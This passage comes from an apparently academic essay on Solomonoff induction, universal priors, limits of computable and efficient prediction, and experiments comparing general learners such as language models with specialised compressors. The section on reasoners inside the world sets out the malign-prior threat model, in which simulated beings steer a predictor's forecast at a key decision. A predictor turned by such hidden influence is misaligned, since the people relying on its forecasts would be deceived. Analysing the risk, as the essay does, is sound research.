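Two people who know each other's rules can partly solve this problem by mixing them. If each person gives 90 percent of the weight to their own rule and 10 percent to the other's, each mixture gives every string at least a ninth of the probability that the other mixture gives it. The theorem then applies again, and neither person can lose more than 3.2 bits relative to the other. But both mixtures still exclude some computable sequences. Neth regards any such exclusion as a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's method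 was supposed to avoid. He is right, but every usable rule has to make such an assumption, so his point is a better argument against calling a rule universal than against using a very general one.

### Why a bad machine is worse for an agent

A bad choice of machine can permanently impair an agent that chooses actions. The standard example is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that plans with the universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that no result like the invariance theorem can hold for AIXI in general.

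Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers in each round, for a reward between 0 and 1, and take the policy of always pulling the left one. The prior divides its weight between two environments:

- The ordinary universal mixture gets about 1 percent.
- A punishing environment gets about 99 percent. It behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent keeps to the left lever, and pays nothing forever once the agent pulls the right one.

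The agent expects an average reward of at most about 0.01 per round from pulling the right-hand lever, even if the ordinary mixture would predict the maximum reward from it. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from staying with the left-hand lever, it will never try the other. If the left-hand lever pays 0.1 and the right-hand one would pay 1, the agent gets a tenth of the reward it could have had.

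More data don't help, because the two environments make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so their weights never change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later restates the theorem and gives every environment in the class a punishing twin with a much higher weight, so the argument also works for classes that don't contain the universal mixture.

A bias of the same size would barely harm a predictor. The dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading only about 7 extra bits, so its total prediction loss would be at most about 7 bits higher. A predictor observes what happens regardless of its forecast, and each bad forecast lowers the weight of the hypotheses behind it, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the reward its own policy will get, but it can be completely wrong about the lever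 it never pulls without making any bad forecasts about what it observes.

Even guessing the next symbol can go wrong in this way if an agent earns a reward for each correct guess and cares about future rewards. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one symbol in three right and so earns 1/3 per round, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment has no effect.

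Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about its first m rounds. The machine first reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so AIXI expects the same reward from every sequence of actions. This takes a handicap of m bits, so a longer lifetime requires a more biased machine. A dogmatic prior, by contrast, can do lasting harm with a handicap of 7 bits.

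The same constructions undermine Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score. AIXI gets the highest score when measured with the same machine it uses, but it can score close to the lowest when measured with a different one. Some machines give nearly the highest score to an agent that does nothing.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. An agent with the dogmatic prior would then sometimes act on the 1 percent hypothesis and might discover that the right lever is better. But in some environments the punishment is real, and Leike and Hutter warn that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration is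 much safer where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. In one class of such environments, the ordinary Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally without special exploration, provided it looks further and further ahead.

### The search for a privileged machine

All these problems would be smaller if there were a good reason to prefer one machine. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, and most people would agree, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that settles which machines qualify. Hutter once suggested allowing only machines that a fixed reference machine can imitate with a short translator, and one could also require a short translator in the other direction. But someone still has to choose the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter point out. The test is also too weak, because the dogmatic machine can pass it in both directions if its policy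 is simple. The translator then needs only a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and the size of the bias, and my gruesome machine above would be no harder to describe.

Yudkowsky suggests that a reasonable machine should need few wheels and gears to build under our laws of physics. This criterion would exclude the most elaborate machines, and it fits the fact that physical laws take little code on ordinary computers. But it makes the choice of language depend on a fact about our universe, much as Norton says every induction does. It also leaves many small machines to choose from.

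Müller tried to find a measure that didn't depend on any machine. He noticed that his rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general. A machine that has already read some input behaves like a new machine, so feeding in random bits produces a random walk from one universal machine to another. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for averaging the probability of a string over all machines.

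No such pattern exists. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each imitating the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the chain may never come back. He compares the chain to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself.

Müller's second argument is more general and applies to any computable renaming of the output strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s. Renaming the outputs of all machines leaves the pattern of imitation between them unchanged, so a machine and its renamed version must get the same weight. Since each machine has infinitely many renamed versions, equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable weights, but renaming their outputs gives another set that is equally justified. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will run into this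 ambiguity. Users of Solomonoff induction face a similar choice even after choosing a machine because, as Neth notes, there are many ways to write something like the state of the stock market as a string of bits.

For prediction, the question could be settled in practice without a unique machine, by showing that all the machines people seriously propose can imitate one another with translators that are short compared with the data. Researchers could write these translators for a few dozen small languages, and the length of each would be an upper limit on the disagreement. If the limits were a few hundred bits, the choice among those languages would hardly matter for a million symbols, though it could still decide the case of the 40 patients. With so few data, a careful user could compare the hypotheses in several languages and distrust any conclusion that changed with the language. Muhlstein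 could fairly reply that programmers' languages resemble one another because their designers learned from the same world.

Even with short translators, the choice of description language can still matter for agents, since a bias of 7 bits can be ruinous. Resolving this would require a standard of good behaviour that doesn't depend on the machine and doesn't reward an agent for walking into traps. Leike and Hutter leave open what such a standard could be.

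## Whether a reasoner with limited computation can be general

A biased choice of reference machine adds a fixed number of bits to a Solomonoff predictor's loss, but no computer can run such a predictor. Context-tree weighting and meta-induction can run on real computers because they cover far smaller classes of predictors. How general a predictor can be between these extremes depends on whether it must finish its calculation quickly or only eventually.

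### Why no program can compute the universal prior

The universal probability M(x) adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. Computing it requires knowing which programs will ever print x. A program that has run for a million steps without printing anything might print x at the next step or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle such questions for every program.

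One can still approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding each program's weight once it prints x. The total only rises as it approaches M(x). A forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as they grow. Suppose the programs found so far give a weight of 0.02 to a 1 and 0.01 to a 0, so the forecast for a 1 is 2/3. If a slow program with a weight of 0.03 then prints a 0, the forecast drops to 1/3. Nobody can tell whether such a program is still to come, so the approximation's margin of error is never known.

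No program, however clever, can compute Solomonoff's forecasts. The proof uses Putnam's construction, which always prints the symbol to which a given rule assigns the lower probability. If a program could compute Solomonoff's forecasts, the sequence built against them would be computable too. By dominance, Solomonoff induction would then lose only a finite number of bits on that sequence. But it would also lose at least 1 bit on every symbol, so its total loss would be infinite, a contradiction.

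For simple rules, Putnam's construction produces quite ordinary sequences. If it prints a 1 whenever the two forecasts are equal, it produces 101010… for Laplace's rule, which used 103 bits for 100 symbols of that pattern. For the repaired version, which keeps separate counts after each symbol and starts as if the previous symbol were a 0, it produces 11001100…. Further repairs only change which sequence defeats the rule.

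Putnam directed his argument at Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap accepted that no machine could invent scientific theories, but as late as 1966 he believed that a mechanical procedure could often calculate how strongly observations support a given prediction. Sterkenburg writes that people generally take Putnam's proof to show that no universal prediction method is possible. This is correct for computable methods.

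A forum post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, argues that even uncomputable priors have a gap of this kind. For any prior, "the smallest number to which this prior gives less than some extremely small probability" is a short description of a number, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description would have given that number a higher probability. One commenter replied that the phrase doesn't count as a description, because nobody can use it to compute the number. The poster answered that unknown, uncomputable physics might allow a device that finds it. The gap matters to someone who wants a prior that covers every conceivable world, but much less to a reasoner that can't handle all the computable ones.

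### Powerful predictors have to be long

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg shows that no short, computable rule can learn to predict every simple sequence, even with unlimited time and data. He says that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. But Putnam's construction produces a sequence that a given predictor gets wrong at every step, using a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a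 constant.

This limit is nearly exact, because Legg also constructs a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns to predict every sequence a program of up to n bits can print. The predictor contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then follows the first of these that agrees with the data. Once there is enough data, these h programs are exactly the ones that print forever. Almost all of the predictor's length comes from h. No short program could compute h for large n, because the predictor could then be short too, which the limit rules out.

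These bits are hard to obtain because they are facts about which programs run forever, and neither data nor calculation reliably supplies them. Length alone is not much of an obstacle, since a thousand bits is 125 characters of text and engineers write programs millions of times longer. Legg also proves that beyond some n, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems, it is impossible to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity n. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

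But the sequences that require long predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program prints within 2^n steps, for all large enough n. Before predicting symbol n + 1, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first that matches the data. Presumably any sequence that people meet falls within this limit, so Legg's theorem about length hardly restricts prediction in practice. The predictor's running time is a much tighter restriction. After 50 symbols, it needs up to 2^102 steps to predict the next one, which would take a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second about 160,000 years.

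### Short programs that no efficient predictor can learn

Cryptography suggests that this delay cannot be removed in general. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. It is secure if no efficient test can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no efficient predictor can guess the next bit of its output from the bits before it noticeably better than chance.

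A widely used pseudorandom generator in the programming library JAX encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose such a generator takes 10,000 bits to write down, has a 256-bit seed and produces a million bits of output. The output can then be described in about 10,256 bits, so Solomonoff induction would have a total log loss of at most about that many bits on it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the best efficient model of an n-bit output has an expected log loss above n − 2 − nε, where ε is the largest advantage an efficient test can achieve in distinguishing the output from random bits. If ε is negligible, an efficient predictor's expected loss is nearly the full million bits.

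Putnam's sequence defeats one chosen rule, but a secure generator defeats all efficient rules at once. A specialist who knows the generator's seed can predict every bit quickly and without error. Universal induction guarantees that Solomonoff's mixture falls behind this specialist by at most the length of the specialist's program. Efficient general rules have no such guarantee, and here they fall behind by a million bits. The seed takes only 256 bits to write down, but knowing it reduces prediction loss by far more than 256 bits for a reasoner who can't search through 2^256 seeds. The localist is therefore right that special knowledge can be irreplaceable for bounded reasoners.

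Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if *one-way functions* do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Several theorems connect the existence of such functions with the difficulty of finding short descriptions. In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, Impagliazzo and Levin studied problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the seed behind a given output. They proved that if an efficient program can generate hard examples of such problems, then some problem of this kind is hard on examples picked uniformly at random.

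Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a natural problem, computing K^t, is "mildly hard on average". Here K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x, at least slightly larger than that length. Mildly hard on average means that for some polynomial p, no efficient randomised algorithm finds the correct value for more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) suggests that this can be read as saying that efficient procedures can't reliably recover the length of a string's shortest fast description from the string alone.

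Anyone who could compute K^t for every string could recognise pseudorandom output, because its K^t is tiny and that of coin tosses is almost always large. The theorem is harder to prove than this because pseudorandom strings are so rare that an algorithm could be right about nearly all strings and still be wrong about every pseudorandom one. With a 256-bit seed, for example, at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits are possible outputs. Liu and Pass's result implies that if cryptography is secure, no efficient program can exactly measure the regularity that a fast universal predictor would use.

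### Penalising slow programs

One response is to build running time into the prior. Leonid Levin introduced the underlying idea in 1973 as a method of search for problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Levin search* runs all programs side by side and gives each ℓ-bit program a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. If an ℓ-bit program solves the problem, Levin search takes about 2^ℓ times as long as that program would alone. For a program that needs a microsecond, this is about 13 days if the program is 40 bits long and about 4 × 10^16 years if it is 100 bits long.

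The corresponding measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one more bit of code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* similarly gives less weight to worlds that take longer to compute. In Arbital's dialogue, Yudkowsky objects to such priors because he sees no reason why slow worlds should be less probable. Each extra line of code picks out one of several possibilities that must share the available probability, whereas running a program for longer doesn't involve choosing among possibilities.

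His other objection is that these priors all but exclude quantum physics. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate a quantum computer. If a world's laws allow a quantum computer with a million qubits (its basic units of memory), an exact simulation would take about 2^1,000,000 steps. The resulting penalty of about a million bits would give that world a prior probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who really believed in the speed prior would be certain in advance that our world lacks such physics.

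A defender can answer in part with the same dialogue's argument that a megabit of evidence overcomes a prior of 2^(−1,000,000). The speed penalty applies once, and running the quantum computer a thousand times would raise it by only about 10 bits. But this answer doesn't extend to very large systems. The visible universe has about 10^80 atoms by the dialogue's count, and if the penalty for simulating all of them exactly grew with their number, no observer could collect enough data to overcome it.

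A better reply is that a speed prior need not express beliefs about the world. MDL's defenders treat their preference for simple models as a strategy, and a bounded forecaster can treat a preference for fast programs the same way. Nobody can make forecasts with a program that takes 2^1,000,000 steps, whatever the world is like. Physicists predict most quantum experiments by approximation, and they can check some answers that they couldn't have predicted. If a quantum computer factors a large number, for example, a fast program can't predict the first factor, but it can find the other by division once the first appears. This reply concedes Yudkowsky's point about belief, which is that someone who wants to know the laws of physics should not count running time against them.

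Neither version of the penalty solves the problem of secure generators. A program that contains the right seed is short and fast, so the speed prior gives it plenty of weight, but the predictor still has to find that seed among 2^256 candidate seeds.

### An efficient universal predictor, on one assumption

Solomonoff recognised in 1964 that nobody could run his method, and proposed replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a time-limited version. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) conclude in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that a fast way to measure complexity would yield a fast way to predict.

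They assume that an efficient randomised algorithm exists that estimates complexity within certain limits. For every string x of length n and every time limit t, its estimate must, with high probability, satisfy

K(x) ≤ estimate ≤ K^t(x) + O(log n)

where O(log n) stands for an error of at most a constant times log n. The estimate may therefore fall anywhere between the length of the shortest program of all and the length of the shortest fast program. The assumption would follow if problems with easily checked solutions were easy on average.

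Hirahara and Nanashima construct a single predictor that works for any environment that is a randomised program of s bits printing a series of n-bit symbols within t steps. The predictor receives s, t and n, but not the program. A forecast is accurate if the probability it assigns to every event is within ε of the true one. Given enough rounds, the predictor is accurate in at least a fraction 1 − δ of them on average. It runs in time polynomial in t and needs at most s × n² × ε^(−6) × δ^(−5) rounds, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

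For a 1,000-bit environment that prints single bits, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, this is about 10^14 rounds. A second version, which must be given the number of rounds in advance, needs about s/(ε²δ) rounds, or a million in the same example. Its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, so it grows quickly as the share of bad forecasts is reduced. Even a predictor with unlimited time would need about 110,000 rounds, again ignoring constants. As with Solomonoff induction, the data required grows in proportion to the length of the environment's program.

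If secure generators exist, however, the assumption is false. The estimating algorithm would have to return a number not much above 10,256 for a million bits of pseudorandom output, but almost always nearly a million for a million coin tosses. It would therefore be an efficient test for telling the two apart, which security rules out. Most cryptographers expect that no such test exists. An efficient predictor that worked in every efficiently computable environment would also break these generators, so any proof that one exists must rely on an assumption that conflicts with cryptography.

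Hirahara and Nanashima also define a family of efficient algorithms, with one setting for accuracy and one for running time. They prove, without any unproven assumption, that if some efficient algorithm can predict the next bits of a source to any fixed accuracy, a member of this family can too, for long enough sequences. They show that such sources are exactly the ones whose data an efficient code can compress, block by block, to nearly their Shannon entropy. This extends the equivalence of prediction and compression to reasoners with limited time.

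The theorem is the closest known counterpart of Solomonoff's guarantee for bounded reasoners, but it may require an impractical amount of data. For example, a program that contains one fixed 256-bit seed counts as efficient, so the family will eventually match it, but possibly only after so much data that trying 2^256 seeds would take far less work than reading it all. The paper acknowledges that its algorithm may be too slow for practical use.

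### Entropy for a bounded observer

All this makes the term "low-entropy environment" ambiguous. A million bits from a secure generator fit into about 10,000 bits, so by the usual definition they have very low entropy, yet no efficient reasoner can exploit this. Finzi and colleagues propose measures that depend on the observer's computing time. Among all probabilistic models that run within a time limit T, they take the program P that minimises

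length of P + expected log loss of P on the data

The two-part code of minimum description length (MDL) can be given a time limit. The length of the best program within that limit is then the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use. The program's expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

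| n bits of data | Shortest description without a time limit | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101… | very short | very low | very low |
| Coin tosses | about n bits | about n bits | very low |
| Output of a secure generator | seed plus a short program | about n bits | very low |

An environment is then low-entropy *for a given reasoner* if the two quantities add up to far less than the raw length of the data. The sum never increases as the time limit rises, so an environment that is high-entropy for a slow reasoner can be low-entropy for a fast one. The definition has to average over random seeds to produce the last row of the table. If the seed were fixed, the best program could contain it, and the output would look simple even though nobody could have learned the seed from the data.

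Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that all change at the same time. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules, and 8 bits are enough to specify one. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first.

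With rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks quickly learned to predict almost perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training and learned much more structure than with either of the other rules. All three would be equally easy for a Solomonoff predictor, because each law is short and the first row determines the last. The experiment doesn't show that rule 30 is unpredictable for every efficient method, although researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to run backwards.

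A second experiment with rule 54 bears on Norton's view that induction depends on local facts. A reasoner with enough time can apply the rule step by step, which takes a very short program, but one with less time has to learn which shapes travel across the row and what happens when they collide. In the experiment, networks that predicted the final row directly learned more of this structure as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the amount of structure in the best model suddenly dropped. So a bounded reasoner may need a lot of local knowledge even in a world with one simple law. Chemists need facts about elements partly because they can't derive them from quantum mechanics in time. A general method can still acquire this knowledge, but it will have to store a model much longer than the law.

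The order of the data can matter to a bounded reasoner too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but the reverse is hard. Putting the position first left more unpredictability but also led the networks to learn more structure. Those networks solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were much more accurate at judging which side had the better position. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are the same for both orders, apart from a constant.

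Epiplexity is difficult to measure. The simpler of two methods adds up how far a network's loss during training exceeds its final loss. This method is not rigorous, and its estimates are typically several times those of the other method. The other method encodes a training run explicitly and takes 2 to 10 times as long. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), both estimates take too much computation to guide a network's training directly. With these methods, Finzi and colleagues found more structure in web text than in chess games, and least in small photographs, where over 99 percent of the information looked random. These figures depend on the networks and the amount of computation used, and the researchers stress that a high value doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

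### Reasoners inside the world they predict

The theorems so far place the predictor outside its data, but every real reasoner is part of the world it predicts. A speaker in Arbital's dialogue objects that Solomonoff induction puts "a hard, Cartesian wall" between the reasoner and the world. She doubts that such a reasoner could understand that wine affects its emotions, or predict that dropping an anvil on its own head would end its observations. The other speaker replies that the mixture makes only a bounded number of errors relative to any program that does reason as part of the world. This answers the objection well for wine, which a reasoner can drink more than once, but poorly for the anvil, because the reasoner can't learn from a fatal error. The guarantee also requires a computable world, and a world that contained a working Solomonoff predictor and reacted to its forecasts, as Putnam's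 sequence does, would not be computable. A bounded reasoner avoids that paradox but can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, so it has to rely on a simplified one.

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu have argued that the universal prior could be malign. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If those beings realised that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior, they could make part of their universe print that person's observations correctly until an important decision, then print something that served their own aims. If the shortest such program has 990 bits and the shortest program that stays correct has 1,000, the manipulators have 1,024 times the weight when the decision comes. Dominance limits the damage to about 10 bits of log loss, but one wrong forecast may be enough. One reply is that the beings would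 have to work out which predictors exist and what they observe, and that selecting the right part of a simulated universe as output takes extra bits, which might leave the correct program ahead. Another is that a speed prior would heavily penalise programs that simulate the evolution of a civilisation. The dialogue supports the premise more than the conclusion, since Yudkowsky would be surprised if no very short program could obtain excellent predictions from a simulated civilisation, but says it isn't obvious how to give its members a reason to make them. Nobody can run the universal prior to check which programs dominate it. For predictors that people can build, the risk depends on whether their search ever reaches programs that contain such reasoners, which a limit on running time makes less likely but doesn't rule out.

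## How general rules compare with specialised ones on real data

If secure pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient rule can learn every pattern that has a short description. But few people need to predict the output of such generators. In practice, people want to know how well a general rule does on photographs, speech or patient records compared with a rule built for the task. Machine-learning experiments can answer this if they account for everything that went into each rule.

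### What a fair comparison has to count

A general rule and a specialised one should learn from the same data and face the same test cases. If an expert spends a week adjusting a method to one dataset, the comparison should count that week, along with the knowledge built into the method's design. For example, a convolutional network, long the standard design for computer vision, applies the same small filters across a picture because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. Compression contests count some of this knowledge by assessing the program as well as the compressed file. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) required entrants to submit a decompressor and limited them to 8 GB of memory.

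A pretrained network, which learns from a large collection of data before it meets the task, is harder to classify as general or specialised. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) start from the ideal case, a network with the lowest possible average log loss. If its training sequences come from many tasks, this network predicts exactly like a mixture of those tasks, each weighted by its share of the training data. By dominance, on a task with a share of one in a million, its total log loss is at most 20 bits higher than a specialist's. A pretrained model is therefore general relative to its training tasks, and its makers choose the prior when they choose the data. It may be a well-tuned rule for one very broad environment, such as internet text, rather than a generic rule for every structured environment.

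Real networks only approximate the ideal mixture. Suppose a network's total log loss per sequence, averaged over the training tasks, is 0.01 bits higher than the mixture's. For the task with a share of one in a million, this small gap raises Li and Teng's bound on the extra loss relative to a specialist from 20 bits to about 15,850.

Their construction shows that losses of roughly this size can occur. Take a fully predictable sequence whose opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. After this opening, the network forecasts 50-50 for 10,000 symbols and so loses 10,000 bits. The opening is so rare that the mistake adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. If engineers raised the task's share of the training data to 1 percent and the network came equally close to the new mixture, the bound would fall to about 12 bits. A network can therefore score well on average and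 still perform very badly in an unusual field, so a fair test has to report results for each field. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop the proofs, which they say they checked.

### Simplicity bias in neural networks

A learner has a *simplicity bias* if it tends to fit data with simple functions when complex ones would fit equally well. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes modern neural networks as having this bias even before training. It credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues with showing that the map from a network's weights to the function it computes favours functions of low complexity. Dingle and colleagues found the same pattern in RNA folding and other maps.

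Goldblum and colleagues looked for the bias in a network whose design didn't suit the data. They took tables of data such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, packed the pixels into a greyscale image and trained a small vision network to predict the labels. The network's filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring pixels in these images had no meaningful relation. The network still predicted unseen rows well, and a bound based on its compressed size explained most of its performance. The analysis doesn't compare the network with methods built for tables, so it doesn't show whether a badly chosen design learns as well as a suitable one.

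They also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The average probability GPT-3 assigned to sequences fell exponentially as their complexity rose, much as the universal prior's weights do. The preference for simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in the smallest. This preference could have come from the training text, which contains plenty of simple sequences.

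An experiment with untrained networks rules out that explanation for at least part of the effect. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older language model, random weights and had it generate a million strings of ten bits. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the block it repeats, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. If all 1,024 strings were equally likely, each would appear about as often as any other, but the untrained networks produced strings with short blocks exponentially more often. Training on text strengthened the preference. This is evidence of a bias towards repetition, which is only one kind of simplicity. For example, the digits of π also have a short description, but an untrained network would not be expected to generate them.

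### Choosing among many models

Practitioners often inspect their data and pick a model to suit it. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a general rule can make this choice without local knowledge, by having a computer test every candidate on held-out examples. By their formula, with 100 million candidates and 20,000 held-out examples, there is a 99 percent probability that the winner's error on new data is within about 2.4 percentage points of its measured error. (They give the looser figure of 3.4.) They admit that training 100 million models would be far too expensive, but their argument shows that the number of examples needed isn't the obstacle.

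A vision model close to the state of the art fits into 280 characters of code, so they expect that only tens of thousands of examples would be needed to select from all models of that length. This seems too optimistic. At 8 bits per character, 280 characters are 2,240 bits, and the same formula then allows a gap of 20 percentage points with 20,000 examples. Reducing the gap to 2.4 points again would take about 1.35 million examples.

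It is more practical to build a preference for simplicity into one flexible model. In one example, a high-degree polynomial is fitted with a penalty on each coefficient, and the penalty grows with the square of that term's degree. This model predicts at least about as well as a low-degree polynomial when data are scarce, and about as well as an unpenalised high-degree one when data are plentiful. The regression that take-the-best outperformed in Gigerenzer and Brighton's comparisons had no such penalty.

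Goldblum and colleagues did something similar with two image networks. GoogLeNet, the smaller network, does better on the CIFAR photographs, while ViT-B/16 does better on ImageNet, a much bigger dataset. They combined the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network, and the combination worked well on both datasets. The user doesn't have to decide in advance whether a dataset counts as small or large, but does have to train both networks.

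### Language models as compressors of images and sound

A more demanding test compares a general rule with specialised ones on kinds of data the general rule was not trained for. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale pieces of photographs and recorded speech. Their largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned mainly from websites, books and code. The table compares the models with PNG and FLAC, which are standard formats for images and audio, and with the general file compressors gzip and LZMA2. It gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the models.

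| Compressor | Text | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla beat the image format on images and the audio format on audio. (The abstract gives lower figures than the detailed results, 43.4 and 16.4.) Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that the result is explained by pictures or sounds that some websites may contain as encoded text. The model started afresh every 2,048 bytes, so it must have picked up the regularities of each piece from its beginning.

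The small transformer, a network of the same general type with 3.2 million parameters, is an example of a rule tuned to one environment. It compressed Wikipedia better than any of the standard programs but more than doubled the size of photographs and speech, because it predicted text with high confidence. On random bytes, which nothing can compress, its output was 224 percent of the original size and Chinchilla's was 100.8 percent.

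Chinchilla loses its advantage over LZMA2 when the model's own size is included. At 2 bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 GB, so the model and the compressed file together are about 140 times as large as the gigabyte they encode. On photographs, it saves 9.9 percentage points relative to LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 1.4 TB of them to make up for its size. The small transformer takes up only 6.4 MB. Including that raises its compressed size for Wikipedia from 17.0 to 17.7 percent of the original, still well below LZMA2's 23.0 percent.

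Whether to count the model's size depends on the question. It has to be counted when asking whether the photographs have a short description, as Goldblum and colleagues did when they compressed labels. The figures that leave it out are more reliable for judging whether a rule predicts unfamiliar data well, because a model trained on text can hardly have memorised these photographs. By that standard, the result is strong evidence that regularities learned from text carry over to other kinds of data.

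Chinchilla's result against PNG is weaker evidence against specialised compressors in general. PNG has to work quickly on ordinary computers, and pieces of 32 by 64 pixels give it fewer patterns to exploit than whole photographs would. Chinchilla also had some help. *LUMI* (2026) explains that a language model isn't a complete image compressor, because somebody has to convert pixels into the text units it reads and convert its forecasts back into pixel probabilities.

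Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues later trained smaller models on 165 GB of raw text, image and audio data, separately and in combination (*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, 2025). They confirmed that large pretrained models compress worse than standard algorithms when the model's own size is counted, and that simply cutting the number of parameters makes the predictions worse. The small models could learn to handle several kinds of data well but, unlike the large ones, generally did poorly on kinds they hadn't seen. This is what one would expect of a mixture that gives those other kinds hardly any weight.

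### Networks trained on the output of random programs

A model trained on human writing has learned a lot about the human world. Some researchers have removed this advantage by training networks only on data generated by random programs. If the programs are varied enough, the ideal network would implement a version of Solomonoff's mixture with limits on program length and running time.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of random programs written in a minimal language of seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and output at most 256 symbols, and each network saw about 64 million sequences. Drawing the programs from a suitable non-uniform distribution produced 137 times as many interesting ones, and the paper proves that the corresponding mixture is still universal. This is convenient for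 engineers, but it also confirms Sterkenburg's point that universality restricts the prior very little.

The researchers first tested whether networks can learn to behave like a mixture. They trained some on tree sources, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor, and the largest networks matched its performance on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, and LSTMs, an older type of network, performed best. Context-tree weighting has no such limit on length, so in this respect the hand-built rule was more general than the networks, even though its model class is far smaller than the set of all programs.

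Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks trained on random programs on new tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers' accuracy on these rose slightly above random guessing, a very weak baseline, and the LSTMs did best on the tree sources. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal, and note that random programs don't necessarily give much weight to the tasks people care about.

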